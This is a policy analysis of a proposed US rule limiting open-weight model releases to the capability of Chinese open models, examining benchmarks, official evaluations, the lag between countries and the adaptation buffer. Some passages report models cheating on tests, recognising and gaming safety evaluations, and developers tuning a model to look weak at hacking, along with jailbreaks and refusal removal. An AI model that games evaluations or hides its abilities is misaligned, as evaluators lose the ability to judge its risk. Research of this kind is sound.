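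The new model must then not score higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, except by a negligible amount, and the developer must know of no other change that would increase the risk. Developers make this comparison separately for each risk. Suppose the reference scores 60 on a hacking test and 40 on a biology test, and the new model scores 30 and 45. An aggregate like the one in Note 2 would rank the new model below the reference, because its average is 37.5 against 50. Under the Code, the new model could qualify on hacking but would need the full assessment for biology.

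The larger difference is that the Code requires more of a reference model than being available to download. Under the July cap, a dangerous Chinese model would have permitted an equally dangerous American one. Under the Code, a developer could use Kimi K3 as its reference only if K3 had passed the full assessment, since it came out a year after the Code. The date exception is weaker, because an open model from early 2025 could qualify without that assessment as long as the developer had no good reason to think it unsafe. A developer that has never looked closely may have no such reason.

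## Can anyone tell whether two models are equally capable?

In April 2026 CAISI compared the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek had picked for its own technical report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). Under a cap set at V4's level, the choice of tests would have determined whether an American company could publish a model as strong as Opus 4.6.

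### Training compute

The simplest measure is the number of training operations, which Note 2 of the AI Diffusion Rule used. Like MTOPS for computers, it is a single figure, but it is only a rough indication of what a model can do.

Two models built on the same base can differ widely in hacking ability. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and launched GLM-5.3 in August. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, the product of the first long stage of training, and all the gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools. Z.ai found that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected, and that the new model scored more than twice as high as the old one on tests of exploiting software flaws. Japan's AI safety institute also found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled,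 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

A limit based on the base model's training would have treated the two models as equal. A limit based on all training would have counted the extra work, but it could not have shown that hacking had improved more than other abilities.

### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. On the CyberGym benchmark, which tests how well a model analyses software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). A cap based on CyberGym alone would have let Anthropic publish the weights of Mythos 5, which the US government had ordered it in June to keep from foreigners. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 did worse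 than Western models on other security and coding tests.

Two hacking tests can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Kimi scored higher on CVE-Bench, by 50.5 per cent to 42.2, but lower on Cybench, by 40.0 to 49.5. If the release limit had been set at Kimi's level, gpt-oss would have been legal to publish based on CVE-Bench but illegal based on Cybench.

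Benchmarks also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
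| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 looks slightly better than Opus 4.8 on the first two tests but is far behind on the last two. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, and a test on which all three models score close to full marks cannot show which would do better on harder problems.

Some benchmarks are faulty. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research institute Epoch AI had looked at eight more benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

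### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges tests

A composite scale relies less on any one test. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two benchmarks on the list, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

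In practice Epoch starts with the scores, and its software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best account for all of them at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, because other models that took both sets link them. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted for guessing, fall between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes provide little information.

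The scale has no natural units, so Epoch sets it by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It reports every other model's score with a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The index works well for following progress over several years, but it would be awkward to use as a legal limit. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows that developers reported some of the underlying scores themselves, and its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists making the scores properly comparable as future work. Epoch also recalculates the index as new results arrive, so an unchanged model's score can change. A home developer could publish a model one point under the cap in March and find in April that its recalculated score was one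 point over.

CAISI uses a simpler formula from the same family, in which every task has the same slope. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 per cent of the time on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving.

### A tie that hides a difference

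The table gives invented scores, in per cent, for a published Chinese model A and an unpublished American model B. The five fields and their equal weights are those CAISI used for DeepSeek V4.

| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 20 | 60 |
| Software engineering | 70 | 60 |
| Natural sciences | 80 | 75 |
| Mathematics | 95 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 65 | 65 |

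The two models have the same average score, so a cap based on that average would let the American company publish B, even though B solves three times as many hacking tasks as A. The release would greatly help anyone who wanted to attack a hospital's computers.

The same thing can happen with CAISI's and Epoch's scales, although they are not plain averages. The more tests a composite contains, the less each one matters. If three of 41 tests concern hacking, a model that does 40 points worse on each of them can make up the loss by doing about 3 points better on each of the other 38. The same objection applies to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI has proposed as a yardstick.

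A separate scale for each field avoids this. Epoch has one for hacking. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on that scale and matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for every model instead of one. But each narrower scale rests on fewer tests, so its errors are larger.

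### Direct tests of hacking and biology

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack software in a sealed environment. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine.

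A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole operation. "The Last Ones", which the British and American institutes used for Kimi K3, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds can therefore attack a small, badly protected network once it has a foothold, which is still a substantial capability.

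Biology is much harder to test this way, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a dangerous virus and see how well the result works. Testers instead measure related skills, such as spotting a mistake in a laboratory procedure. A model can do well on these tests and still fail to give a novice enough help to carry out the laboratory work.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included sensitive biological questions. It measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether the answers were right. A cap for biology would need a measure of accuracy, since a model that confidently gives wrong answers adds little danger.

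### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI came close to making the comparison that a rival-indexed limit needs. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that testing the model as released would not be enough, because an attacker could train it further. The researchers did that training themselves and measured the result.

They imagined an attacker with expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. First they trained away the model's refusals. It then complied with almost every harmful request and kept its general abilities. Next they made two versions, one as strong as they could make it in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

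The researchers compared these versions with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add. They also compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. The o3 comparison addressed absolute risk, which a limit based on rivals' releases does not take into account.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in procedures. On long written answers, its lead over all three was small enough to be noise. It was clearly ahead on only one of OpenAI's four tests, a new one about troubleshooting experiments, where the original gpt-oss was also ahead. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it beat a DeepSeek model with web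 access by roughly 3 to 5 points. Against o3, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three.

The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking barely improved on the original. It scored below o3 throughout, and no model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

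OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk, and the results contributed to its decision to publish. But the retrained gpt-oss scored above the best Chinese open model on some biology tests, so a rule like the July one could have blocked the release if it set a strict cap with no margin.

The main weakness is that the Chinese models received no malicious training and mostly worked without a browser, so the scores probably understate their maximum capabilities. This bias is cautious because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison, and the researchers argued that a rival that still scored higher must really be stronger. A government that tested foreign models more thoroughly than American ones would have the opposite bias and would approve models it should not.

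The researchers also acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools fairly basic. On some tests the margin of error was several points, as large as most of the differences they were trying to measure. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though SecureBio took part in some of the testing.

Later work on open models cites the study, including the framework by Tse and colleagues and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Official testers have so far used a lighter method. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 eleven months after the study without testing any model with its trained refusals removed. Giving both models equal malicious training would be the better comparison, but it multiplies the cost of each evaluation, and OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every model in its study.

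### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published the longest official series of comparisons between Chinese and American models. The table shows how its findings changed in a year.

| Date | Model | Ability | Cost and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks | A comparable American model cost 35 per cent less on average; weak safeguards |
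| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than V3.1 | Neither reported |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a similar American model on 5 of 7 tests |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in hacking | Refused most openly malicious questions but helped to build attacks |
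| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Well behind the frontier in hacking, ahead of GLM-5.2 | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Most capable open model at hacking | Hacking assessment |

The first report covered 19 benchmarks, including private ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to obey hostile instructions hidden in their material. These findings are important for a company choosing a model, but less so for a cap on open weights, because users can easily remove refusals from them.

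CAISI's cost results changed direction between September 2025 and May 2026, and they depend on which American model it used for comparison. For V4, only GPT-5.4 mini met CAISI's conditions on ability and price. V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test.

CAISI's method has several strengths. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, and some of those benchmarks were private. It downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, so it doesn't need the Chinese developer's cooperation. It also reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that the model is running properly.

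But the evidence for a particular field can be thin. Hacking made up a fifth of V4's overall score, and CAISI measured it with a single benchmark, estimating the result from a subset of the tasks. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the answer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first DeepSeek report with the words "American AI dominates".

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, two models with equal scores might still carry different risks.

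### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 would have been the first serious test of the July proposal. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model gained full control | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
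| Average progress through the simulated network | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not stated | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The test results show a wide enough gap between K3 and the best American models to rule out a model as strong as Mythos 5 under a hacking cap set at K3's level, but they would not settle a close case. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The testers also estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error for K3 was wider than for other models.

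Even the same test of the same model can produce two official scores. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench earlier in July, and the joint assessment put it at 24 per cent. A difference in set-up might explain this. The difference between the scores is small, but it is a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and K3.

One critic argued online that K3 writes at great length and had probably run into the limit on tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. An attacker with more money could use more, so K3's true ability may be higher than its score. The security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it hosted itself. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

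GLM-5.3 soon overtook K3. On 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. They judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

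Independent testers broadly agree that the Chinese model is dangerous and still behind. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In a controlled test, Epoch had the model study security patches that had not yet reached users and build attacks from them. The model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, Bogaart and colleagues reported. That price may be more useful to a regulator than a percentage, because it gives some idea of who could afford the attack.

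### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which can include public benchmarks. If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, its score partly measures memory. A developer can also train a model on tasks very similar to those in a popular benchmark without copying any of them. The model may then get better at those tasks but barely improve at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

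Private tests help to detect both. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60. The gap was much smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, at 75 per cent against 79. Leaked questions could explain the difference, but so could PortBench's greater difficulty, since a harder test can separate models that score about the same on an easier one. The discrepancy still shows why a regulator should not use a developer's published scores as the reference.

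As in the encryption dispute, the companies bound by a limit could not check a secret result. A private test also stays private only while nobody can collect its questions. CAISI protects the questions by testing open models on its own servers, but it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services.

A model can also cheat during the test. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found the model had reached some correct answers by breaking the instructions. Testers who checked only the answers would have overrated the skill they were testing. Some models also notice that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones.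 A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

### Unequal elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting the best out of a model, and a comparison is fair only if both models get equal amounts of it. For example, CAISI's mathematics tests used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without that prompt. On a test where the leading models differ by 2 or 3 points, the wording of the prompt could therefore decide which came first.

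Testing models under identical conditions does not always treat them equally. CAISI gives models the same budget and the same basic agent software, but a fixed budget favours a concise model over a long-winded one. If each developer were asked to supply its own best set-up instead, the American company applying to publish would have a strong incentive to supply a poor one, and the Chinese company might not take part.

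Safeguards cause a similar problem. CAISI switched off the outer filters of the American closed models when it tested them, because a refusal would otherwise have looked like a lack of ability. The refusals trained into the models remained. If the home model refuses more often than the Chinese one, it may score below the cap even though its abilities exceed it. Once its weights are public, someone will remove the refusals and make those abilities available.

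### Improvement after release

A score describes a model on the day of the test. After publication, other people connect the model to better tools and train it further. Z.ai more than doubled its scores for exploiting flaws between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without a new base model. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same.

OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. They added specialised practice to a model that had already had extensive general training, whereas Z.ai expanded its post-training as a whole. Nobody can yet predict from a model's score how much it will improve with more training.

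If outsiders improve the Chinese reference model, the ability in circulation rises, and the limit ought to rise too, even though the Chinese company has published nothing new. But outsiders will also improve the American model once it is out. Suppose both models score 150 at release, and a year of work by others takes the Chinese one to 153 and the American one to 160 because it is easier to train. The American release would have looked harmless at first, but a year later the best available model would score 7 points higher because of it. A regulator would therefore have to estimate how far others could improve each model, and do so before the American one was public.

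### What an error means in months

On the Epoch index, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An error in points therefore translates into time:

months = 12 × error in points / 14

Assuming that Chinese open models improve at the same rate, a 3-point error in rating the Chinese reference model shifts the permitted release date of an American model by about two and a half months. If testers rate the reference model too high, an American company can publish that much earlier than the rule should allow, and if they rate it too low, American developers wait that much longer than they should.

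Errors of this size are easy to make. Suppose the reference model and the American model both score 150, each with a 90 per cent range of 3 points either way, and the errors are independent. The chance that the American model is actually more than 3 points stronger is then about one in eight. A government could guard against this with a margin of −5 points, but that would hold American open models back by about another four months.

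The choice of tests can matter far more than the statistical error. CAISI gave V4's score a 28-point margin of error on its own scale. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than GPT-5, V4's nearest American equivalent, and came out roughly eight months later, so 28 points represents about two weeks of progress. But switching from CAISI's tests to DeepSeek's changed the estimate of V4's lag by six months. Running each test more times would reduce only the statistical error.

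## How far behind is the rival, and what does delay do to the rule?

A cap at the Chinese level would have kept the weights of a model like GPT-5 unpublished for more than eight months. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. The Chinese open model GLM-5.1 fell just short in early April 2026, with 149.94, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April with 151.6. OpenAI kept GPT-5's weights closed anyway, but an American company with an equally strong open model would have had to wait until 20 April, plus however long officials needed to test Kimi.

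Most of that wait comes from Chinese models' lag behind American ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about three months to two years.

### The estimates

Epoch AI and CAISI estimate the lag mainly from general test scores. A July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers only hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relayed an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Ahmed gave a longer estimate in late November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave investors the longest estimate, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

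| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models from any country | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
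| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open models and American models | 4 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |
| Liang, May 2026 | Chinese and American computing power | 2 years |

Seven months was also the figure in circulation in July 2026, when the administration was discussing the cap.

### Why they disagree

The choice of tests explains much of the spread in these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI includes private tests, which helps explain its long estimate for DeepSeek V4. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate of four months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune the models more to public tests.

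The method of counting matters nearly as much. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 falls between GPT-5's 150 and the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi was eight and a half months behind if the lag is counted from the release of GPT-5, which it had overtaken, but five months behind if it is counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which was still better. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. Its standard for catching up is also lenient. It recalculates the index many times from resampled test results, and the open model needs to score higher in only 5 per cent of them. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

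Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, with a range of six months to a little over nine. The gap in points is the better guide for a release cap, because an American developer would have to wait until a Chinese model matched its own model's score. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the general lag in the first half of 2026, and both of CAISI's overall figures fall within it.

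In hacking, the lag depends on the length of the task. On AISI's 70 short tasks, which test skills such as web attacks and cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

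Some headlines compare a Chinese model with an American one that is no longer the best. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot's new model had matched a closed American one within 93 days. But the new model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Other headlines don't measure the gap in time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, which readers can't convert into months without knowing how fast the scores rise.

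Liang's two-year gap is in the resources for building models. He told investors that China has 5 per cent of America's computing power. If American computing power grows about 4.5-fold a year, it grows about twentyfold in two years, which would put China two years behind. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January that the gap in performance and computing power may not have narrowed at all.

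A company with fewer chips can still come close on tests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes this to Chinese developers' talent, loopholes in chip export controls, and large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Anthropic wants tighter controls, and founders talking to investors have reason to stress how many chips they need. The founders' view is useful evidence of how the lag may change, but a cap would depend on the models that Chinese companies actually publish.

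### Three delays

An American developer would have to wait for a Chinese company to build an equally capable model and publish the weights, and then for American officials to test that model and announce a new limit.

The time between training and publication is the hardest to measure. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Estimates of the lag generally count from a model's release, so they leave out any time a finished American model spends inside its company and understate the American lead. The Chinese company Moonshot published K3's weights about ten days after it launched the model as a service.

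Testing can be quick. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out, and UK AISI and CAISI needed only a week for K3. But the K3 assessment covered only hacking and used a selective set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Neither assessment was binding. Once a score decides whether a company may publish, companies will contest it and government departments will argue over it. The surviving export regulations give officials five months to announce a finding of foreign availability, and officials in the 1980s usually took much longer.

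The following sum is illustrative. It assumes a seven-month lag, a five-month wait for a new limit, and progress of 14 points a year on Epoch's index:

Lag: 7 × 14/12 ≈ 8 points

Testing and announcement: 5 × 14/12 ≈ 6 points

Together they put the limit 14 points, or a year, behind the American frontier. With the best American model at 174, as in November 2026, American developers could publish models up to about 160. If the seven months run only to a Chinese model's launch as a service, waiting for its weights would lengthen the delay, but a ten-day wait like K3's would add less than half a point to the gap.

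The same delays set releases back further when progress is faster. Gemini 3 Pro led the index with about 153 in November 2025, so the frontier rose by roughly 20 points in the following year. Epoch recalculates its scores, so the comparison is approximate, but at that pace the five-month wait alone would set releases back by more than 8 points.

In this sum, the 8 points from the lag are abilities that nobody can download yet, so holding them back may protect people. The other 6 points are abilities that anyone can already get from the Chinese model, so by the argument that justifies the rule, withholding them from American developers achieves almost nothing.

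A slow assessment may also be out of date by the time it is finished. If officials had started assessing GLM-5.2 when it came out on 16 June 2026 and taken five months, they would have finished in mid-November, after both K3 and GLM-5.3 had overtaken GLM-5.2. Fixed review dates also cause delay. If officials review the limit every six months and need a month for testing, a new Chinese model will take between one and seven months to affect the limit, or four on average.

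### What a short delay buys

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders have some time before an open model has it too. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner called this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the first model with a given ability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but the cost of matching it falls so fast that a gaming chip may be enough within a couple of years. To stop the ability from ever spreading, a government would have to control more and more ordinary computers. Toner thinks this would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom, so she would use the time to prepare instead.

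For hacking, she suggests helping operators of power grids and similar systems rework their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

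Firefox's experience suggests that defenders can do a lot in a short time. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers had early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. In July, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training centre, told Duncan that a Chinese open model would match Mythos by the end of the year. By September, Anthropic's researchers thought that the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview could, so the buffer for that ability had lasted about five months, though GLM-5.3 still trailed on some tests.

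Fixing a bug protects users only once they install the update. Until then, attackers can study the fix and use it to attack the old version. Installing it may take only days for a browser that updates itself, but years for a hospital with old equipment. Five months would hardly help in developing a new vaccine, though it might be long enough to extend DNA screening or buy masks.

When the buffer ends, the price can also fall sharply. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with the closed Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another pairing, the cost was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

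The buffer ends no later than the day a Chinese company publishes. An American cap can only stop an American company from ending it sooner, so the cap's value depends on whether one would. In April 2026 Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6. Publishing its weights would have shortened the buffer by about three months for the abilities that separate the two models, and a cap would have prevented that. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored 140.8 in August 2025, when a Chinese open model already scored 145.8, so a cap based on the general index wouldn't have delayed its release.

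Toner supports limited delays of this kind and thinks spotting dangerous abilities earlier could also gain time. For example, companies can run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. But she warns that the buffer could be too short if several threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to deliberate misuse. She is much less confident that society could adapt in time if a model itself might escape human control.

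### What American open developers lose

American open developers would always publish behind their Chinese competitors. Suppose an American company finishes a model that matches the best Chinese one on the day of the Chinese release. It waits five months for officials to raise the limit, and by then the best Chinese open model is about 6 points better. Customers who want the strongest open model will still download the Chinese one. If officials took three weeks, the American model would be less than 1 point behind, a gap most customers would probably not notice.

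Planning would be difficult too. Training a large model takes months, so a developer would have to guess what Chinese developers would have published by the time it finished. If the limit rises 14 points a year, each point above it adds 26 days of waiting. A company that overshot by 5 points would have to withhold its weights for over four months while newer models came out. It could sell hosted access in the meantime, but its customers might want to run the model themselves. A company that aimed low to be safe would publish a model that was already second-rate.

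### If the rival draws level

The lag also determines how restrictive the cap is. The table uses the same pace of 14 points a year and the same five-month wait.

| Chinese lag | Limit below the American frontier, with instant updates | With a five-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Liang's estimate) | 28 points | 34 points |
| 14 months (Epoch's longest since 2023) | 16 points | 22 points |
| 7 months (Epoch's average) | 8 points | 14 points |
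| None | 0 points | 6 points |

If Chinese open models catch up with the American frontier, the limit rises to the frontier too, and American companies could publish their most capable models as soon as officials had updated it. If Chinese open models overtake the American ones, American companies may not even have to wait for an update, because the last limit officials announced could already be above anything those companies have. In that case, the rule would not stop them from publishing any of their models, however dangerous.

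This follows from the futility argument, but the danger would be greater because models would be more capable than those of 2026 and the adaptation buffer would be gone. American defenders might first encounter a new way of attacking power grids in a model that criminals could download the same day. Officials would have little reason to think this was safe, but a rule based only on the Chinese score would give them no grounds to act. Anthropic argues that a close race would also push companies in both countries to release models faster and with fewer safety checks. If so, the cap would stop working when commercial pressure to publish was strongest.

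It is hard to say how likely this is. K3 ranked third in the world in July, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". AISI also found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. But Epoch found a four-month gap between open and closed models, slightly more than the three months it had found for the period up to October 2025. Ahmed reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation were putting pressure on Chinese developers.

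The United States has the advantage in chips and money. Cheung and Wang put 2025 spending on AI at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies and at less than $40 billion for the comparable Chinese ones. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing tighter controls, but that China could catch up or overtake it by 2028 without them. American open developers would therefore face either a very strict cap or none, depending on how well chip controls work and on other events that have little to do with how dangerous their models are.

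A Chinese lead might also change what China publishes. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, partly because the United States already has stronger models. That reason would no longer hold if China took the lead. Chinese companies might then keep their best models closed, and the American limit would stay where it was.

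## Can the limit be manipulated?

If the cap were set at the Chinese level, Chinese developers' choices would determine how strong a model American companies could publish. A Chinese company could raise the limit by publishing more, help hold it down by keeping its best models' weights private, or distort it by training a model to do unusually well or badly on the American tests. Beijing could order any of these. But Chinese developers usually have commercial or political reasons for their choices that matter far more to them than the American limit.

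| Chinese move | Effect on the American limit | Who gains from that effect | Reason to do it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish stronger weights | Rises | American open developers | Customers, prestige, pressure on American closed companies |
| Keep the strongest weights private | Stops rising | American closed developers, and Chinese open models already in use | Revenue, secrecy, fear of hacking |
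| Train a model to the general tests | Rises above the true level | American open developers, and anyone who wants their weights | Advertising |
| Make a model look weak at hacking | Hacking limit stays too low | Chinese open developers | Looking safe to customers and officials |

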